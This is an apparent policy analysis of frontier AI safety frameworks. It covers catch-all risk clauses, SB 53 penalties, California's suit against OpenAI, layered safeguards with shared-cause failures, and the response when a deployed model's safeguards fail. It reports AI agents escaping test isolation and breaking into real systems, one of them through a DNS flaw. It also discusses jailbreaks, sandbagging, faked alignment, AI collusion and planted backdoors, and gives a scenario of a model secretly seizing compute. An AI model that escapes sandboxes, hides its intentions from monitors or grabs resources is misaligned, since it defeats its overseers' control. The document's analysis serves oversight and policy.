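> This clause applies when anyone gives the company written evidence that a model may cause severe harm, whether or not this framework lists the risk. Within 3 days, the Head of Preparedness records the evidence, sends a copy to an independent reviewer and decides whether it is credible. If she rejects it, she gives the reviewer her reasons in writing. While a credible report is open, the company does not release the model to more users or give it new tools. If the harm could be imminent, the Head of Preparedness suspends the model immediately. Within 14 days, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends a response. Within 21 days, the chief executive decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the model, and signs a written explanation. Within 30 days, the company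 publishes the explanation, without details that would help an attacker. The reviewer, who has seen the full version, publishes an opinion on it. If the company misses a deadline, the limits on release and tools remain until it has completed every step.

Suppose an engineer reports on 4 January that thousands of copies of Larch could make the same mistake in a grid emergency. Under the original clause, the developer could spend months discussing whether it had reasonable grounds for an assessment. The rewritten clause requires it to judge the report's credibility by 7 January, complete the assessment by 18 January, decide by 25 January and publish by 3 February. The reviewer already has a copy of the report, so if the developer publishes nothing, the reviewer can tell the public that it is late.

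The duty to send the reviewer a copy is the most important part of the design, because without it outsiders would not know that a deadline had started. The reviewer also has to be independent. OpenAI's current framework allows but does not require the company to consult outside experts, so it could leave them out of the decisions they would be most likely to object to.

Stopping wider release is a modest restriction, so a false alarm would do little harm. The new clause also discourages delay, because the developer can't keep expanding its sales in the meantime, as it could under the original clause.

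The procedure still can't guarantee a good decision. The chief executive could comply with every step and still sign a poor explanation. Staff might rush a difficult assessment to meet the deadline, and hostile or careless outsiders could flood the company with reports. The credibility check helps with the last problem but gives the Head of Preparedness some discretion, so she could reject a sound warning, though the reviewer would see that she had done so. The suspension for imminent harm also depends on her judgement, but it is needed because a 14-day assessment could not have contained an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

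### The penalty for breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53 lets state authorities enforce some of these promises by penalising developers that break their own frameworks. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan notes. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the law a low floor because a company chooses its own plan and can change it, as long as the company is honest and follows the plan in force.

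This arrangement encourages vague wording, because a developer that makes precise commitments faces more legal risk, even though it is probably safer. Suppose a developer adopts the rewritten clause, receives ten credible reports in a year and completes two of the assessments a day late. If each delay counts as a violation, it could owe up to $2 million, even if nobody was harmed. A competitor that promises to assess risks "as appropriate" could take six months over every report, and the state would have to prove that six months was inappropriate.

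OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in its Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the designated framework under SB 53, has a similar top tier for cyberattack but does not promise to halt development at that tier. It only rules out deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

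If the legal penalty covers only the designated document, OpenAI could break the promise to halt without violating its SB 53 framework. A court might disagree, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. A company can also have good reasons for keeping legal duties separate from more ambitious internal goals, and neither document shows that OpenAI separated them to avoid liability. But the law gives developers an incentive to keep their most precise promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

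Vague wording does not fully protect a developer. Judges regularly decide whether people have acted reasonably, and they could use expert evidence to decide whether a developer's response was appropriate. The court would then be the independent judge that Kaplow's argument requires. The ban on misleading statements also limits how far a developer can exaggerate what it does under a vague clause.

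Lawmakers could remove much of the perverse incentive by requiring every framework to include the same basic procedure. Companies would then gain nothing by leaving out deadlines or named decision-makers. The law could also set small penalties for short delays that a company reports itself, and large ones for ignoring a credible warning or hiding it from the reviewer. Developers would have to investigate such warnings but could still choose their own safeguards.

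### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not on SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework. A claim-by-claim summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also lists no SB 53 claim.

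Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk, and deceptively by misleading the public about the models' safety. He also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the harm such testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society.

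Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he uses this as evidence that the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. He therefore has to show that OpenAI's actions differed from its public statements, which may be easier than proving that it broke a loosely worded framework. The Frontier Governance Framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and the July attack involved experimental ones. Either point could explain why the state chose other laws.

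Both of those laws are themselves catch-alls. Legislators did not have AI agents in mind when they prohibited unfair business practices and public nuisances, but the wording is broad enough for the state to bring a case. Unlike a developer interpreting its own framework, OpenAI will not have the final say on what "unfair" means.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

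The investigation behind the suit shows how difficult verification can be, even for a government. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He claims it responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If he is right, an official with subpoena power could not establish how often OpenAI's safeguards had failed, and a member of the public reading its framework would have much less chance.

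OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI has also published technical and independent reports on the July attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed its case.

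Vinyas considers California's request for a court order somewhat underspecified. Other states suing OpenAI have made more concrete demands, from disclosing incidents to halting the development or evaluation of new models until third parties verify that the guardrails are adequate. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had obeyed such an order. An order simply to stop unsafe practices would leave the parties arguing over what counts as safe.

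## Redundant safeguards and failures with a shared cause

A catch-all clause helps only after somebody notices a danger. Redundant safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth, are already in place by then, so they can limit the harm even if one of them fails for a reason nobody foresaw. They give no protection against a danger that gets past all of them, which the Swiss cheese model depicts as a stack of slices whose holes line up.

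Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they do so in 10% of cases, and the single technique would be safer. Real safeguards lie somewhere between these two extremes.

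### The beta-factor model

Suppose Larch has three safeguards against requests for help with weapons: training that makes it refuse, a classifier that screens each request, and a monitor that reviews whole conversations. Each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the chance that a dangerous request gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But independence is a strong assumption, because it means that when the refusal training misses a request, the classifier is no more likely than usual to miss it too.

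When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can cancel the effect of redundancy, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on how to model them. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that every component fails whenever the shared cause occurs, as the software manual PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The factor β is the proportion of each component's failures that come from the shared cause. For n layers that each miss a proportion p of cases:

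joint miss rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

If a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, that cause lets 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of dangerous requests past all three of Larch's safeguards. The remaining failures coincide by chance in 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of cases. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate if all failures were independent.

| Proportion of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
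|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Adding layers soon helps very little. With β at 10%, going from three layers to five barely changes the joint miss rate, whereas halving β to 5% would cut it to 0.59%.

A weaker safeguard can also add more protection than a stronger one if it fails in different cases from the existing safeguards. Suppose Larch had only its refusal training, and its developer could add one more safeguard. A classifier that misses 10% of requests but shares half its failures with the refusal training would reduce the joint miss rate to 5.25%. A classifier that misses 30% but fails independently would reduce it to 3%. Similarly, Dung and Mai would often favour research on techniques with unusual weaknesses over research on more reliable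 techniques that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when it may defeat two and leave the third working. Analysts of commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These analysts can estimate the inputs from long records of failed pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records and replace their AI models every few months, so the 10% used here is only an illustration.

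Layers can also fail together without sharing any components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that nine in ten of a model's harmful actions are obvious, and each layer misses 5% of those. The rest look like ordinary work, and each layer misses 55% of them. Each layer misses 10% of harmful actions overall. If nothing else connects their failures, all three layers miss about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% if every action were equally hard to catch. An attacker can search for cases that are hard for every layer, so a joint miss rate measured on ordinary use may greatly understate the rate under attack.

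### Several tests of one capability

In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, redundancy covers tests as well as safeguards. Larch's developer could assess its biological capability with written questions, a red-teaming exercise and a laboratory trial with novices. If each test has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%.

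That figure holds only if a single alarm is enough to make the developer act. If each test also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will set off at least one 27% of the time. Requiring two alarms out of three cuts the false alarm rate to 2.8%, but raises the chance of missing a real danger from 0.1% to 2.8%. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff judge all the evidence together without a fixed rule, so outsiders cannot work out how much protection each extra test adds.

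The tests also need to have different weaknesses. A second set of questions run with the same set-up that gave Larch its 55% would probably have produced another low score. A trial with novices would avoid the poor prompt, but a sandbagging model could mislead the novices too. A forecast from Larch's training compute would avoid both problems but would be much less precise.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

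Four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same fault than four teams inside OpenAI. However, their tasks only partly overlap, so if one organisation misses a fault, the others may not be looking for it. All four also depend on OpenAI for access to models, code and data, so if OpenAI unknowingly gave them incomplete records, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

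### Why AI safeguards are likely to share causes

A mistaken capability test can weaken every safeguard at once. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers five practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. Developers use the results of pre-release tests to design the safeguards and set the conditions of release. If Larch's developer believes the 55% score, it may monitor the model less closely and let more people use it.

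Safeguards may also come from the same base model. A developer may find it convenient to build its classifiers and monitors from its own models, but a monitor built from Larch may miss the same dangerous requests that Larch does. The developer could use another company's model as the monitor, but would then have to trust that company with sensitive data. Shared training data causes a similar problem. If the refusal training and the classifier both used the same examples of misuse, both safeguards may miss a kind of misuse that those examples left out.

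Several safeguards may also depend on a model writing out its reasoning honestly. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Testers may read the same kind of reasoning to judge whether a model is safe to release. If a new training method led models to stop writing down such intentions, both the release test and the monitor would become less reliable, and the developer might not notice.

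### Overlap among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for making models behave as intended would fail in the same conditions. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions. The table covers five of the techniques:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers
- AI feedback, in which another model rates them using written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
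- debate, in which two models argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which adjusts the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty

| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
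| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model applies its alignment training badly in new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

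Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current training methods, but five of the conditions could defeat all three. Combining them would therefore provide much less redundancy than combining three independent techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only bad generalisation clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate.

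The other two techniques have fewer weaknesses but place a greater burden on developers. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals, and it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs people to break difficult tasks into parts that weaker models can do. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept such burdens.

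Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement about each technique, not on measured failure rates. Two techniques can share a weakness but rarely fail together, or never do if the conditions that expose it don't occur. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, provide more direct evidence. They deliberately planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard training methods together failed to remove it. Because the trigger was planted, the experiment does not show how often such a failure would arise by itself. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety tests, which may fail for different reasons.

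### One contractor, four developers

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests. One contractor, Irregular, had run all the tests, although the incidents looked like independent failures at four companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four disclosures concerned the same issue.

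Irregular tested models by asking them to attack fictional targets inside a network that was meant to be closed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some test environments had internet access by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that it did.

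Two other incidents that summer had different causes, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The table also draws on *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) and on an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

| Developer | Who ran the test | What the models did | Irregular's fault? |
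|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Broke into three organisations, in one case uploading malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Yes |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target | Yes |
| Meta | Irregular | Exploited a security flaw in a third party's system | Yes |
| Google | Irregular | Broke into three companies' systems | Yes |
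| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Created fake identities, planted malicious code and sent phishing emails | No, the test allowed internet access |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | No, the models escaped their test environment |

The misconfiguration may have weakened two layers at once. It broke the isolation and made the instructions false, so a model trained not to attack real companies could have believed its target was part of the exercise. Irregular stressed that the models had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. However, Anthropic wrote that its model had gone to "extensive lengths" in the attack that involved malicious software, so the false instructions may not fully explain its behavior.

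To calculate the joint miss rate of the safeguards, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which the model had internet access and a reason to use it. The failure rate of six in 141,006 runs therefore cannot be used as the joint miss rate.

Constantin argues that because the incidents share a cause, one faulty test environment, they are mainly evidence about how developers manage suppliers. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, that would be evidence about what the models can do. The shared cause also means that a developer cannot assess its redundancy by looking only inside the company. On 7 August, Irregular would not tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients, and Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

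### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend
- sandboxing, which limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach
- blocking safeguards, which stop dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, which detects unusual behaviour so that people or automated systems can intervene

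In August, OpenAI had named only monitoring, alignment and security as its principles, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The November scheme also weights the layers differently at different stages of a model's life. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the scheme in detail.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
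| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The outside world, for many kinds of user | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without an internet connection. It places three barriers around them: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to get through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and calls security staff.

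On 20 September, before OpenAI published the scheme, an agent in training got around its isolation by using a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

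Here one layer did make up for another, which is better evidence than a diagram of four layers, but it is only one case. It also shows that several barriers can share a weakness. If all three barriers were already in place in September, a single DNS flaw bypassed all of them, and a developer that counted them as independent layers would have overestimated its protection.

OpenAI has removed one possible shared cause of failure from the way it stops research work. Its Control Room system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it still works if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the frontier models' research output also stops.

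Safeguards may become more likely to fail from a shared cause when a model moves from research to internal deployment. Isolation can work regardless of what the model intends or how it explains itself, but it becomes less important once employees need the model to work on real systems. Alignment, classifiers and monitoring then replace much of it. If the classifiers and monitors are AI models with similar training, one blind spot could affect all of these protections. OpenAI still monitors all frontier model use at this stage, but that does not make the monitors independent of the models they watch.

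### What a framework would have to state

Almost any developer can list several safeguards, so a grader needs more than the number of layers to judge how much protection they give.

The list should name the layers that protect against each danger at each stage. OpenAI's four layers are not all equally important at the same time, and a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons does not stop a model from escaping its sandbox. A grader can then use the list to see where only one or two layers would prevent harm.

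To provide evidence that the layers are independent, the developer could record what each one depends on, including its base model, training data, suppliers and computer systems. Anything that more than one layer depends on is a possible shared cause of failure. For Larch, the record might show that the classifier and the monitor both come from Larch's base model. The developer could then replace one of them, or disable a layer in a safe test environment and see whether the others still catch what that layer would have caught.

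The most informative evidence would be a measured joint failure rate. To measure it, developers would need to run every test case through every layer, including sending the classifier requests that the model has already refused, which they usually have no reason to do. If Larch's classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests overall but 18% of those that the refusal training misses, the two layers' failures are not independent. The beta-factor model predicts a difference of that size when β is 10%.

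A few thousand tests can be enough for such a measurement. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, three independent layers that each miss 10% would let through about one on average, while layers with the same miss rate and a β of 10% would let through about eleven. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests, with none getting past all three layers. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested.

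OpenAI already has documents that could contain this evidence. Its April 2025 framework introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how it designs safeguards and checks that they work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal not yet reached. These are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Until developers publish joint failure rates, graders could count layers that share a base model, training data or contractor as a single layer, unless the developer shows that they fail independently.

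## What frameworks provide for when a safeguard fails after deployment

If a request gets past every layer of protection, the harm depends on how soon the developer notices and what it can still do. Suppose Larch has been on sale for three months when someone finds a prompt that defeats its refusal training, classifier and monitor, and shares it on a private forum. The developer has to detect and confirm the failure, restrict the model in the meantime, repair or withdraw it, notify the authorities, and correct the risk assessment in which it judged Larch safe to release.

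*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a developer could organise its response to a safeguard failure. It adapts a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation matters because much of what a developer needs in an emergency, such as a contractual right to cut off its customers, takes too long to arrange once the emergency has begun.

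### Detection and confirmation

The steps before any restriction may take the most time. In a simple model:

dangerous answers = answers per day × (days to detect + days to confirm + days to restrict)

If attackers get five dangerous answers a day from Larch, and its developer takes 2 days to notice the failure, 14 to confirm it and 1 to act, the attackers get 85 answers over 17 days. If the developer restricts Larch on suspicion and confirms the failure afterwards, the attackers get 15 over 3 days.

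Frameworks are fairly specific about how to detect a failed safeguard. OpenAI relies on the same monitoring and incident reports that can reveal unlisted risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, commits the company to keep looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) through red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults.

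Some failures will still escape notice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a popular model produces more data than staff can review, and that staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. A patient attacker can also spread an operation over months so that no single event looks suspicious. In one of their hypothetical cases, the company learns from journalists that its model has been running a campaign to destabilise a small country.

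How developers confirm that a safeguard has failed is much less settled. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether an event is an incident and how severe it is. OpenAI's framework mentions the plan but gives none of its severity levels or time limits, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would allow for a decision.

Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in June 2026 and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria:

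- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The prompt for Larch would score high on the third criterion if it works on the first attempt, but low on the fourth while it stays on a private forum. The fourth score could rise overnight, so a low score there is a weak reason to delay.

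For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary measures in place immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but the promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Its example of that class is a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks.

### Ways of restricting a released model

A developer that runs its own model has many options short of turning it off. The table groups those that O'Brien and colleagues describe. Rollback, which they treat mainly as a fallback for customers, has its own row.

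| Restriction | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers | Attackers can open new accounts or break into approved ones |
| Lower volume | Limit the number of prompts per hour | Does little if one answer is enough to cause harm |
| Blocked functions | Filter outputs, switch off web access, stop customers from fine-tuning | Blocks some legitimate work |
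| Restricted uses | Ban the model from high-stakes applications | The developer must know who its customers are and what they do |
| Rollback | Return to an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Full withdrawal | Take the model off the market, cut its power or delete it | Breaks every product that relies on it |

The right choice depends on the danger. A limit on prompts would slow a model that is producing propaganda, but would barely help against Larch's jailbreak, because an attacker may need only a few answers. Larch's developer could instead block all detailed questions about pathogens until it has a better classifier. Biologists would lose a useful tool, but the electricity companies that rely on Larch would not be affected.

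Rollback works best when an update caused the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users excessively. It could do this quickly because the previous version was ready to use and flattered users less.

### What developers commit to

Few developers specify when they would use these options. The table gives dated versions because the texts change often.

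| Framework | If a released model's safeguards prove inadequate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Interim measures, or withdrawal if those are not enough |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No withdrawal procedure in the policy's main sections |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Response teams contain the incident "if necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The company updates its safety case and may update the safeguards |
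| Meta, February 2025 | The measures for each risk level concern development and release |
| xAI, August 2025 | Possible steps include revoking accounts and a temporary shutdown |

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the most definite provisions, with an order of responses and a final step. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once, the company could use faster interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those did not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The company still judged for itself whether the interim measures were adequate.

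The July 2026 version has no equivalent in its main sections. It makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, responsible for deployment decisions, but doesn't specify what they must do if a safeguard fails. Anthropic also addresses incidents in a separate compliance framework, which covers its duties under SB 53.

xAI's framework deals with the emergency itself. If the company learned of an imminent and very harmful event, it might notify law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, and shut down the whole system if letting it run would make a catastrophe materially more likely. This covers an attack in progress better than it covers Larch, where the developer knows of a jailbreak but not of any planned attack.

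OpenAI's framework doesn't explicitly say that the company must withdraw a released model when a safeguard fails. Its limit on deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk could require this, but a company could also read the limit as applying only to the decision to launch.

### Why withdrawal is hard

Customers build products on a model and come to depend on it. If Larch's developer withdrew the model without warning, electricity companies might lose a system they use to respond to faults, and the withdrawal could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more people use AI models and use them for more sensitive work.

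Two early withdrawals were easier because neither system had been available long enough for many customers to rely on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a scientific-writing model that invented facts, after three days.

A developer that withdraws a model also loses revenue, may owe compensation, and risks permanently losing customers to a competitor whose model has the same weakness but stays on sale. Unless other developers also act, a cautious company can therefore take these losses without making the public much safer.

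Preparation reduces the disruption and losses from restricting a deployed model. Contracts can give the developer an explicit right to restrict the model and require customers in critical industries to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Contracts can also suspend uptime guarantees during a safety emergency, so that the developer isn't under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance club like those in shipping.

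Exempting critical customers from a restriction can leave some of the risk in place. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer decides against keeping approved customers online because attackers could hack their accounts. In another, a model is secretly taking over other users' requests to gain computing power, and it keeps doing so among approved customers after the developer cuts off everyone else.

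### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

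The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The reported failure led to the suspension through a government decision, not through Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic disputes that the failure was serious. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the jailbreak bypassed only this margin. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models.

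On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, puts the suspension at 19 days.

To repair the safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

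The order covered only foreign nationals, but American users also lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A developer that wants to be able to restrict a model by country or type of customer has to build the identity checks in advance.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) disclosed that OpenAI had voluntarily paused access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had not covered. The company later restored limited access. Only a limited group inside the company had been using the model, so the pause was much easier than withdrawing a product from paying customers.

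### Stopping a model quickly

Some failures do serious damage before a committee can meet. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend automatic restrictions where the danger is well defined, and otherwise giving people the authority to act. In their scenario of the model that takes over other users' requests, the security team works out what is happening at 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. The team leader can shut the model down without waiting for approval because the company's response plan already allows it.

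Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling the Andon cord. Giving many people similar authority over an AI model makes a missed emergency less likely but raises the risk of needless shutdowns. A company could limit that risk by letting many people pause the model briefly and only a few extend the pause.

OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping research work, on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives each research job, such as a training run or a test, an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the server running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. If a monitoring system has stopped the job, the server rejects the request. To handle the volume of requests, the system uses a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, so output can continue for up to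 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the research program may keep running but can't get anything more from the model. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or disclosed how often it has used the system.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction, so Control Room can't shorten the time staff take to decide to send it. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive an alert about a research job should pause the job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But in the DNS incident of 20 September, the work continued for about two and a half hours after a person began to investigate.

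Control Room also would not stop a product like Larch, because it covers research jobs, not released models. OpenAI said in its announcement that its customer servers are more centralised and already have systems for taking a model down.

### Notice to authorities

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the Code, the developer reports to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under SB 53, it reports to California's Office of Emergency Services or, when people are in immediate danger, to a suitable authority such as the police.

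| Rule | Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
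| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

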